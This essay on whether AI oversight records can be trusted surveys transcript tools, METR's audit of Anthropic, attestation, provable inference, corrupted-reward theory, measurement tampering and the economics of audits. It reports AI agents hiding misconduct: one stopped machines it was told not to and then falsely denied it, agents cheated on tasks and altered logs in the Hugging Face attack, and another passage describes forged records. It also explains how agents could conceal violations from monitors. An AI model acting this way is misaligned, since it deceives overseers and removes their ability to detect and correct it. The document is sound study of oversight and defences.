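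The transcript is exposed to the same three parties as any other oversight record, and METR found in May that outsiders had already probed an evaluator's systems. Even an authentic transcript may be too long for anyone to read.

### Reading a run of 13 million tokens

Researchers at AISI and the firm Meridian Labs built a free software package called Transect to help with this problem. Their paper, *Transect*, demonstrates it on a single run, in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 received a research brief drawn from an unpublished machine-learning paper and had to write its own manuscript on the same question. The main agent made 554 tool calls and delegated work to sub-agents 79 times. Together the agents generated almost 13 million tokens, about as much text as a hundred novels, and the sub-agents produced 89% of it.

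Transect numbers each of the main agent's outputs and arranges everything else along that sequence. Some of its scanners copy facts already in the transcript, such as token counts and messages from the people running the test. Others use a language model to label what the agent was doing, with categories the reviewers define. Each label links back to the passage it describes.

For example, a model classified one event as a sub-agent "responding to assessment". A reviewer who follows the link finds that the sub-agent was told to address nine criticisms of the manuscript and then opened the document containing them. The researchers caution that opening the document does not show that the sub-agent fixed anything. A reviewer would have to check its later edits.

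The timeline also shows that the test's operator sent the agent 57 messages, many of them to sort out permissions, although the operator did not direct the research. An evaluation report that left out these messages would lead readers to overestimate what the agent could do without help.

The labels also need checking. Claude Opus 4.7, the same model that drove the agent, labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times. All five labels for the type of research activity agreed on 474 outputs (82%). This agreement is evidence of consistency, but a model can make the same mistake five times, and the researchers had no human labels for comparison. Only two outputs were labelled as forming hypotheses. The agent may have had few ideas, or it may have had them while doing other work, which a single label per output would miss. The labels link to the transcript, so a sceptical reader can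 look for such ideas there.

However, the links all end at the stored transcript, which in this case came from the agent's harness, OpenClaw. If a harness added a false line, a reviewer could trace a label to that line, find that they matched and conclude that the label was right. Closer reading would help only a little, since readers often fail to notice altered logs. Transect lets reviewers check an interpretation against a record, but somebody else has to establish that the record is authentic.

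A record can reveal some gaps. Researchers found 922 cases in which one agent session opened a file that another had written, but they could not determine the purpose of 558 of them. They suggest that harnesses also record file versions and what each agent received when it opened a file.

They also looked up the manuscript's references in three public databases of research papers, a check that did not depend on the transcript. They could not confirm 18 of the 46 references, compared with 4 of 69 for the human-written paper. A missing entry does not prove that the agent invented the reference, but the harness has no control over those databases, so anyone with the two manuscripts could repeat the comparison.

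### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Testing an AI company's public models cannot show how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR investigated this question at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to METR's report, as quoted by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic provided training metrics, benchmark scores for internal models, forecasts and interviews with staff.

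*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models, so it had to trust Anthropic's records for most of the links between those models and their scores. Nothing suggests that any of the records were false, but METR could not have checked them by rerunning the tests.

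Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the rate were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times the earlier one.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can see only part of the basis for METR's findings. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warns that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

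The published part includes an analysis of a composite benchmark score, which rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Brinsa notes that other assumptions about task difficulty give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A reader could not rule out from this analysis alone that the pace had barely changed. METR had other reasons for its conclusion, but it acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement of them "much more than would be ideal".

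The assessment also showed why outsiders benefit from reading internal documents. In August, Anthropic's public risk report stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public wording was defensible, but it gave readers a weaker impression than the private report would have, and it did so without anyone having to alter a record.

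Readers can see where a report has been redacted, but if they see no redactions, they could easily assume that it contains everything important. Anthropic's February 2026 report contained no redactions that the company asked METR to comment on, but METR noted that the report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal test suites and a staff survey. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

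### Confidentiality and the new access agreements

A House of Commons committee has also tried to obtain the unredacted report and the omitted information, but Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to provide either on 4 December 2026. White (2026) says in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the material is commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepts that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify and calls this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

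The argument has some force, because if AI research is accelerating dangerously fast, publishing the details of how one company did it could make the danger worse. But this does not explain why a parliamentary committee could not read the material in confidence. A company could also use the same justification to withhold evidence that was merely embarrassing, and the public would have to rely on METR to notice. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary to get any report at all, but wants the US Congress to subpoena the full version.

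Anthropic's preferred solution is to give more outsiders access. Its *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. The company argues that some safety information could help malicious actors or competitors, so evaluators should see it and share their reasoned conclusions with the public. It was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. It has also signed an accord with the White House in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

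METR's six-member team has company hardware and almost the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of the team's risk analysis. This is a clear improvement on the earlier review, which Anthropic could have blocked, and on the Hugging Face investigation, where investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. Assessors who can search for themselves are more likely to find a record that nobody thought to show them. But Anthropic's staff and software still write the records, and the November assessment shows that a company can redact most of the key evidence even when the assessors control their own conclusions.

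### Evidence before verification

Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, thinks the discussion of auditing has started in the wrong place. In the personal essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that verification requires a precise claim, and that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute. Researchers also lack settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to do well on that benchmark.

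Cotra therefore wants investigators to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Rival companies could then copy safety measures that work, because they learn about one another mainly through public documents. Scientists outside the industry, who stand to gain less from rapid progress, could help decide what counts as safe. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

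The argument fits well with Zhao and colleagues' requirement that people specify a claim's policy and decision rule before seeking a verdict on it. The claim "Our models are under control" does not meet this requirement. Cotra still sees a role for checking specific promises, such as a commitment to slow development, and these may already be precise enough to verify.

Publication has limits too. Cotra accepts that readers would have to trust evaluators not to lie, and that companies' trade secrets will rule out complete openness. The Hugging Face report described its methods but did not include the investigators' prompts or code. Readers must also trust the company that supplied the records. METR's report on Anthropic, published six weeks after Cotra's essay, shows how far practice is from Cotra's ideal, even though METR wanted to publish more.

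### How far an audit trusts the company

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At higher levels, auditors rely less on what the company tells them and examine the whole organisation, rather than mostly assessing particular systems.

AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, which Fortune (2026) describes as some outside testing with limited access. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all developers of frontier AI. They recommend AAL-2, which involves more access to private information and less reliance on the company's statements, as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

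METR's assessment of Anthropic seems closest to AAL-2, because METR saw a lot of private data but had few ways to confirm it independently. The levels are useful mainly because they make this limit explicit. An auditor who reports "AAL-2" also tells readers that a company determined to deceive the auditors might have succeeded.

Reaching the higher levels would require auditors to replace some of their trust in the company with their own checks. Four kinds of check could help, each covering a different part of the path from model to score.

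### Running the test again

An outsider who repeats an evaluation gets new transcripts that the company did not write, and can study them without relying on the old ones. If the results are similar, the original score was probably not made up. Repeating the evaluation is the most direct check on the test environment, the scorer and the report.

A rerun does not show what happened in the original runs, and differences between the two sets of results are hard to interpret. Suppose a company reports that its model solved 60 of 100 tasks, and in a rerun the model solves 52. If the model succeeds on some attempts and fails on others, chance alone could typically produce a gap of up to about seven points between two such scores, so a gap of eight is weak evidence that anything is wrong. More runs would show whether chance explains the gap, but *Transect* notes that long agent evaluations are so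 expensive that testers can afford few repetitions.

The outsider also needs the model. The company can provide access to it, but the outsider then has to trust that it is the same version, and unreleased models may not be available at all.

### Evaluations inside attested hardware

Some computer chips can certify which software they are running, a process called attestation. When a program starts, the chip signs a hash of it with a private key that the manufacturer built in. If the program also hashes the model's weights and the test questions, and has the chip sign those hashes along with the score, an outsider can confirm, without seeing the weights, that this program produced this score from this model.

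The chip runs the model normally, so attestation needs far less extra computing than a cryptographic proof of the same work. Most of the effort goes into adapting the evaluation to the hardware and having someone trustworthy read the program. The program has to be read because a hash identifies software but does not show that it does what the company claims.

The outsider still has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's resistance to tampering. Attestation also does not show that the company published every run. The company could have run the test ten times, each with a valid signature, and released only the best result. If an agent uses websites or databases outside the attested machine, the information they return is only as reliable as those sources.

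*Beyond Training* lists subverting attestation and lying about which model is in use among the threats from organisations that deploy AI. It rates twenty ways of governing models in use, some of which are for verification. Fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial products, but that assessment assumes a cooperative deployer and users with limited to moderate capabilities. None of the twenty is adequate against a deployer with a state's capabilities. The ratings are mainly one researcher's judgement, although a second rater agreed exactly on five of the seven they both rated.

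### Proving that a model produced an answer

A cryptographic proof can remove the need to trust the hardware. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic and outside collaborators released in November 2026. The provider publishes a commitment, a short piece of data that ties the provider to one set of weights, and then supplies a proof with each response. Anyone with the commitment can check that the committed model produced the response.

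To prove a score, a company would prove that the model produced each answer and let readers run the scoring program on the answers. If the company used the same commitment when serving customers, they could check that they were getting the evaluated model. This would connect the tested model to the deployed one more directly than any other check here.

The developers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. Pogorelec gives these figures:

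| Task | Cost |
|---|---|
| Preparing the commitment | About 39 minutes, once per model |
| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens a second on one high-end GPU |
| Storing a proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 megabytes |
| Checking that proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads |
| Computing required | About 72 times that of running the model normally, or 94 times under the heaviest load |

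If proving time and proof size grew in proportion to length, proving 13 million tokens, the number generated by the agents in the Transect example, would take one GPU about 33 hours and produce roughly 240 gigabytes of proofs. Proving a real agent's work would take more computation, because the agent has to reread earlier text as it works. That is manageable for an important evaluation, but few companies would accept a 72-fold overhead for everything they serve. Proving one response in a thousand would add only about 7%, but customers would have no proof for the other 999.

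The developers also used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the protocol is sound, meaning in practice that nobody can construct a passing proof of a false claim. They do not guarantee that their paper, the Lean version and the running code describe exactly the same system, so people still have to compare the three.

Even a perfect proof covers only the step from the model's input to its output. In the earlier example of the harness that reported failed tests to its model as passed, a proof would confirm that the model gave its reply to that input, but not that the input was true. It also would not reveal runs the company left out or show that the benchmark measured anything useful.

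### Detecting a substituted model

Outsiders can also check for a substituted model without the provider's help. They send the same questions many times and compare the answers with a reference set from the model the evaluators tested. Models differ in how often they give particular answers, and the differences show up over many samples.

Suppose the tested model answers "yes" to a question 70% of the time, and a cheaper model does so 50% of the time. In 100 attempts, chance usually moves the result by about five percentage points, so an outsider could tell the two models apart fairly reliably. Detecting a substitution is much harder if the provider uses the cheaper model for only one request in ten. The overall rate would then be 68%, and the outsider would need about 2,100 attempts just for the two-point difference to reach twice the usual chance variation.

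This test costs little beyond the price of the requests, and asking several questions would reveal more than asking one. But the result is a probability, and it does not identify the cause of any difference. A new system prompt, a software update or a compressed copy of the same model could all change the answers. A match is not conclusive either, because a provider that recognised the test questions could send only those to the original model. If the company supplied the reference answers, the outsider also has to trust another of the company's records.

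## What each proposal can still do when its records are corrupted

Reruns, second writers and cryptographic proofs all make records harder to corrupt, but each leaves gaps. A reader therefore also needs to know what a proposal is worth if someone corrupts its records anyway. Engineers use the term graceful degradation for a system that, when part of it fails, shows that something is wrong and keeps some of its value. A lift that stops at the nearest floor during a power cut degrades gracefully. To test an oversight proposal in the same way, a reader can ask three questions about each record it uses:

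- Does the failure show before anyone acts on the result?
- What can the reader still conclude?
- Can anyone repair the loss, for instance from another copy or by running the task again?

A one-line edit to a log can be much harder to recover from than a large gap. Suppose the server that holds the invoice agent's log loses an hour of entries. If the entries are numbered, the gap is obvious. The monitor can still check the other hours, and the bank's statement can fill in any missing payments. If an employee instead edits one search result, nothing looks wrong, so nobody looks for another copy.

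### Learning from a corrupted reward

The theory of what a learner can do with false feedback predates today's AI agents. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied agents that learn to seek more numerical reward. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward.

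They write the true reward in a situation *s* as *Ṙ*(*s*) and the reward the agent observes as *R̂*(*s*). A corruption function *C* connects the two:

*R̂*(*s*) = *C*ₛ(*Ṙ*(*s*)).

*C*ₛ leaves the reward unchanged where the sensor works and turns every reward into 1 in the shower. The definition also covers software bugs, deceived supervisors and hijacked channels, so it would apply to a debate verdict that changed before it reached the training program.

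Everitt and colleagues prove that if corruption can take any form, no learning method can guarantee good results. The proof pairs each possible world with one where the true rewards are reversed. Suppose a robot can shower or bake cakes, and its sensor reads 1 for showering and 0 for baking. The sensor may be right, or it may reverse the rewards, so that baking is actually worth 1 and showering 0. The robot gets the same readings in both worlds, so it can't tell which one it is in.

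If the robot showers for *h* hours out of ten, it earns *h* in the first world and 10 − *h* in the second. These add up to 10, so in at least one world it earns 5 or less, when it could have earned 10 if it had known which world it was in. Whatever the robot does, it risks at least half of the largest possible loss.

Knowing that records may be corrupted helps surprisingly little. Everitt and colleagues also considered an agent that pursues only the true reward and treats each reading as evidence of it. They constructed cases in which at most two situations have false readings and this agent still does almost as badly as possible. With 100 situations that might be corrupt, it ends up getting a reward of 0.01 per step when it could have gotten 1. Similarly, an auditor who distrusts a log but has nothing to compare it with cannot tell which entry is false.

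Other sources of feedback can solve the problem. In another of the paper's examples there are two situations, each truly worth 0 or 1, and readings taken in at most one of them are false. If they are two rooms, the possibilities are:

| What each room's sensor reports | Reading in room 1 | Reading in room 2 | Possible true values of rooms 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own room | Room 1 is worth 0 | Room 2 is worth 1 | 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 1 |
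| Both rooms | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |

If each sensor reports only on its own room, either reading could be false. If both sensors report on both rooms and agree, their shared answer must be correct, given the assumption that they are not both wrong.

Two sources are enough here only because they agree. If they disagreed, the agent would know that one was false but not which. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can always learn the truth if it can observe each situation from somewhere known to be safe, or from more than 2*q* places, where *q* is the largest number of places that could be corrupt. With more than 2*q* places, the majority is always right, so the agent needs three sources if one could be false and five if two could be.

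The same reasoning applies to oversight records. If at most one writer is unreliable, a second writer's record can reveal the failure, and a third writer's can repair it. Records that one party could corrupt count as a single source, however many there are. The whole invoice file is therefore one source, because the harness wrote every line.

A developer without another source can still limit the damage by optimising less hard. Everitt and colleagues analysed an agent that chooses at random among many situations with high readings instead of going to the one with the highest. If no more than 0.1% of situations are corrupt and good ones are common, the agent loses only about 6% of the best possible reward. This suggests that developers who train models on doubtful records should stop short of maximising the reward.

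### When every sensor agrees

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (ELK), a 2021 report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu, made faulty sensors central to alignment research. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault that people watch through a camera. If someone tampers with the camera, the diamond can disappear while the picture stays the same. The AI may know that the diamond is gone, so the problem is how to train it to report what it knows rather than what a person watching the camera would believe. The two answers match in every case that people can check, so training on those cases cannot distinguish between them. The report left the general problem unsolved.

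Two years later, *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned a version of it into a test. Measurement tampering means making several measurements show a good result that did not happen. In one of the paper's four datasets, each example is a short program in which the vault is a list containing a diamond, and a protector and a robber take turns acting on it. Three measurements check the vault's contents for shine, hardness and a written description. In some examples, the diamond is gone but all three measurements still pass because of decoys or altered code.

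A detector trains on 5,000 examples without tampering and another 20,000 that may include tampering, with nothing to indicate which ones do. In 40% of the 20,000, all three measurements pass and the diamond is there. In another 10%, all three pass but the diamond is missing, so a reviewer who trusted three passing measurements would be wrong one time in five. This fits the theory of corrupted rewards, since three sources offer little protection if the same program can interfere with all of them.

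A model that correctly predicts even falsified measurements probably represents the tampering internally, and Roger and colleagues hoped a detector could learn to find that representation. Their methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance. The researchers themselves wrote the tampering into the examples instead of training an AI to tamper, so the test may not resemble what a capable model would attempt.

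Another of the datasets consists of stories in which an AI must reach a profit target and an auditor then checks the bank's website, phones the bank and analyses the transactions. In one story, the AI forges a website and transaction records. The bank is the obvious second writer for the invoice agent too, but it can serve as one only if the auditor contacts it by a route the agent does not control.

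*The Agent Knew* (2026) applies the idea of using a model's own knowledge to agents. It describes forecasting unauthorised actions, and false reports about them, from a model's internal states. In one episode, an agent at a simulated company stops a group of computers it had been told not to stop. It asks for permission only afterwards, is refused, and then reports that it did not stop them.

A reader can tell that the report was false because the simulation's log contradicts it. Roger and colleagues likewise needed examples they knew were free of tampering. Such detectors may eventually let an overseer rely less on records in daily use, but developers still need authentic records to build and test the detectors.

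### How auditing can increase concealment

An agent that expects an audit may decide whether to leave evidence. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) analyses this choice using the economics of law enforcement. In its model, an agent can take an authorised action or a more rewarding unauthorised one, and it can give up some of its payoff to conceal the unauthorised one. The developer sets the chance of an audit and the sanction, which for an AI system can be a penalty in its training objective.

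In simplified form, a violation is worthwhile for the agent if

gain − cost of concealment > chance of audit × chance that the evidence survives × sanction.

Suppose the sanction for a violation is 20 points and evidence of an open violation survives 90% of the time. An agent that conceals its violation loses 2 points but reduces the chance that the evidence survives to 20%. One agent would gain 2.5 points from a violation, and another would gain 10.

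| Chance of audit | Agent that would gain 2.5 | Agent that would gain 10 | Chance of catching the second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Violates openly | Violates openly | 9% |
| 20% | Obeys | Violates and conceals it | 4% |

At the lower audit rate, concealment isn't worth the 2 points it takes from either agent's payoff. Doubling the rate makes violations unprofitable for the first agent, but the second agent's best option becomes a concealed violation, which averages 7.2 points, compared with 6.4 for an open one. If each agent ran 100 times, doubling the rate would reduce violations from 200 to 100 and expected detections from 18 to 4. A developer who counted only detections would think the higher rate had reduced violations much more than it had.

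Auditing every run would still leave the second agent 4 points ahead, but a larger sanction would deter it. To find the audit rate needed, Gans and Holden divide the agent's net gain by the chance of detection that remains after concealment, take the largest value the agent could achieve, and divide that by the sanction. With a sanction of 100 points, the rate is (10 − 2) / (0.2 × 100), or 40%, and with 1,000 points it is 4%. But if the agent could erase all the evidence for 2 points, it would gain 8 points whatever the audit rate or the sanction. The developer would then need to improve the evidence, reduce the gain from violating the rules, or make the agent give up more points to conceal a violation.

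Rare audits with severe sanctions also depend on the agent not knowing which runs the developer will audit. Gans and Holden show that if an agent can find out by spending resources, the audit rate cannot fall below a certain level, however large the sanction.

They apply the model to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and conclude that the attempts they know of to alter the evidence of the main violation failed. They blame the sanction and the timing of the audit decision. The agents expected to be disqualified, but disqualification could at most take away their credit for the task, and stopping earned them nothing. Cheating on an impossible task was therefore never worse for them than giving up. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) reports that 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. OpenAI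 has since begun to reward models for identifying a broken task or stopping safely, which reduces the gain from cheating.

Hochberg shows that concealment can also spread without any agent calculating the odds. If training penalises only the cheating that a monitor detects, it still rewards undetected cheating, which becomes more common. Suppose a task is impossible, success earns 1 point, and cheating and concealment each subtract 0.05 points. In Hochberg's model, the penalty eliminates concealed cheating only if the monitor detects more than 90% of it. Below that level, the share of runs the monitor flags can fall while cheating continues undetected.

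OpenAI cites this danger as its reason for leaving rewards unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag a training run. Hochberg also proposes comparing the training monitor with an independent one that plays no part in training or in choosing between model versions. If the training monitor raises fewer flags over time but the independent monitor does not, the model has probably learned to conceal its cheating. The comparison depends on accurate assumptions about how often each monitor detects each kind of cheating.

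Both accounts are mathematical models, and real agents may respond to incentives less neatly. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a stated sanction may not change which action an AI system prefers, and that an agent may lose nothing by concealment if it uses the developer's resources. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gives some reason for caution. In its registered tests of cheating on coding tasks, a threat of review deterred only one of the models, whereas a single sentence stating the rule stopped the cheating in all of them.

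In discussing the Hugging Face attack, *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) points out that a more credible check on how agents obtained their answers gives them a stronger incentive to tamper with the evidence, but that this is no argument against auditing. A developer who increases auditing should therefore improve the protection of the records at the same time.

### Five proposals compared

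The table applies the test to five proposals. An alteration counts as detectable only if somebody runs the check that would reveal it. "Finding" means published work has proved or observed the result, and "inference" means the result follows from published work but nobody has tested it directly.

| Proposal | Record missing | Record altered detectably | Record altered undetectably |
|---|---|---|---|
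| Debate | The limit on errors no longer covers the whole run, because any missing action could be harmful. (Inference) | The developer can discard the verdict and repeat the debate before training on it. (Inference) | Training rewards whatever the false record favours, and the reward alone cannot reveal the mistake. (Inference from Everitt and colleagues' proof) |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | The monitor can still judge the agent's actions, but not plans it has yet to act on. (Inference) | The monitor has to ignore the text unless the provider can supply an intact copy. (Inference) | A forged, innocent-looking text could persuade the monitor to clear a run that it would otherwise have flagged. (Inference) |
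| Sealed log | The log can contradict a claim that every action followed the rules, but cannot support it. (Finding: Zhao and colleagues) | An outside checkpoint exposes the change, but does not restore the original entry. (Finding: Bindschaedler and colleagues for exposure; inference for repair) | A false log passes verification if the program that wrote it also sealed it. (Finding: Dai and colleagues) |
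| Log with a second writer | Comparing the two records usually exposes the gap and recovers the missing entry. (Finding: Dai and colleagues for exposure; inference for recovery) | A disagreement shows that one record is false, but the auditor needs a trusted or third record to tell which. (Inference from Everitt and colleagues' proof) | Both records can agree on a falsehood if the harness supplied it to both. (Finding: Dai and colleagues) |
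| Evaluation | A reader who knows how many runs are missing can calculate the best and worst possible scores. (Inference) | Testers can repeat the affected runs if they still have the model. (Inference) | The score is wrong, and readers will probably notice only if a rerun gives a clearly different result. (Inference) |

How well a proposal copes with missing records depends partly on whether it has to support a claim about an average or about every case. Suppose 25 transcripts are missing from the evaluation in which a model attempted 500 bookkeeping tasks, and the model completed 437 of the other 475. Its true score is then between 437 and 462 out of 500, or 87.4% and 92.4%, which is still useful to a buyer. But the claim that the model never made an unapproved payment no longer has adequate support, because any of the 25 missing runs could contain one.

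Debate is the hardest to repair after an undetected alteration. A developer could return to a copy of the model saved before the corruption began, but would first have to work out when it began. Evaluations are easier to repair, since testers can discard a bad score and run the evaluation again. A sealed log with outside checkpoints is in between, since entries written before the last good checkpoint remain useful if they were accurate to begin with.

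How much chain-of-thought monitoring can still do depends largely on whether the agent's actions reveal the misconduct. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) examined 6,743 trials in which agents broke a purchasing rule by recommending an uncertified supplier. The agent's reasoning mentioned the rule in 96% of these trials and discussed only cost, quality or delivery in the other 4%. If someone deleted the mentions of the rule, the two groups would look alike. A reviewer with a list of certified suppliers could still catch every violation from the recommendations alone.

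Other misconduct has no such list. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. AISI found that experts disagree about whether monitoring an AI's actions will be enough to prevent harm. Methods that read a model's internal activity may eventually help.

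In an article on the Hugging Face attack, Fortune (2026) asked why OpenAI had not preserved about 10% of the logs of its agents' activity, and called for a regulator that could compel companies to hand over evidence. Such a regulator could obtain records that a company had withheld, but not records that no longer existed. To prevent that loss, it would also need the power to require companies to keep their records.

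Using several proposals together helps only if they rely on different records. A developer might have one model debate an agent's work, a second monitor its reasoning and a third score its transcripts. If all three read files written by the same harness, one false entry could mislead them all, so their agreement would provide little reassurance.

### May a proposal assume that its records are secure?

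There is a good case that people who design oversight methods don't need to deal with corrupted records. Cryptographers prove that a protocol is secure if its keys stay secret, and leave engineers to guard the keys. The proofs are still accepted even though keys sometimes leak. Similarly, a researcher can study whether debate leads a judge to the truth when the transcript is intact, and leave a security team to protect the transcript. Both problems are hard, and few people are experts in both.

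The tools for protecting records (separate accounts, write-once storage and outside checkpoints) are also well understood and mostly inexpensive. And no proposal would work on a computer that an attacker fully controlled, since the attacker could replace the judge's verdict or the monitor's warning as easily as the transcript. On this view, demanding that every proposal survive corrupted records mistakes a flaw in the system where a method is used for a flaw in the method.

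Some of the evidence from 2026 supports this view. Hochberg notes that OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed in the Hugging Face attack affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is the company's own account. The transcripts that outside investigators read did contain falsified commands, so the graders and monitors presumably used a different record. The experiment in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* recorded the agents' every action and kept that record outside the isolated environment where they worked. More than a fifth of the cheating agents described code that broke the specification as compliant, but they could not change the record.

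The comparison with secret keys is much weaker when the model under review works inside the systems that hold the records. A cryptographer can usually assume that the attacker is outside the computer where the key is stored, but an AI agent that maintains the logging software is more like an attacker hired to build the key store. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports that agents at the leading laboratories write, edit and run software with light human oversight, and that they can reach production systems, research pipelines and potentially the systems that train and evaluate future models.

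Delaying review also leaves more time for records to be corrupted. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* explains that AI companies use monitors to review their internal agents' transcripts after the agents have acted. The companies worry that a misaligned model could use its access to sabotage efforts to understand the risks it poses. Until the review, the evidence exists only in storage, possibly on systems that the agent or another copy of the model can reach.

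In this setting, the assumption that records are authentic can also become circular. The developer trusts the model because the monitors have found nothing wrong, trusts the monitors because they read authentic records, and trusts the records because it trusts the model not to tamper with them. In cryptography, the assumption that a key is secret does not normally depend on the conclusion that the protocol is supposed to establish.

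An overall reliability figure for the records is not enough either, because it does not show whether the false records are the ones that cover misconduct. Suppose that 10 of an agent's 1,000 runs involve serious misconduct and that 10 of the 1,000 records are false. If the two are unrelated, the chance that at least one of the bad runs has a false record is about 10%. If the agent falsifies records to hide misconduct, all ten bad runs could have false records. In both cases 99% of the records are authentic, but in the second there may be no authentic record of the misconduct. Ordinary tests of a logging system would not reveal this difference because they measure accidental faults.

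Cryptographers openly state their assumption that keys stay secret, and they also study what protection remains when it fails. For example, Bellare and Yee's logs protect earlier entries even after an intruder steals the current key. Designers of oversight methods who borrow the assumption could reasonably be expected to state it and study its failure too.

In many cases, it is still reasonable to assume that records are intact. This is true of a laboratory study of debate if the debaters have no tools that could change the transcript. It is also true of an evaluation that records each run from outside a sealed environment, if someone has tested the seal and the reader trusts the testers. Records also need less protection when the model is weaker or the task has little at stake. An auditor who doubts only the agent can rely on records kept by another team.

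A developer whose agents build and run its own infrastructure would also need to show which records the agents can reach, who else keeps a copy, and how quickly anyone would notice a change. It can make oversight depend less on those records. Zhao and colleagues suggest having a mail gateway check for a valid approval before it delivers an agent's email. If the check works, the gateway blocks unapproved emails, so the developer doesn't have to rely on someone finding the violation in a log afterwards. But someone still has to make sure that the agent cannot rewrite the gateway.
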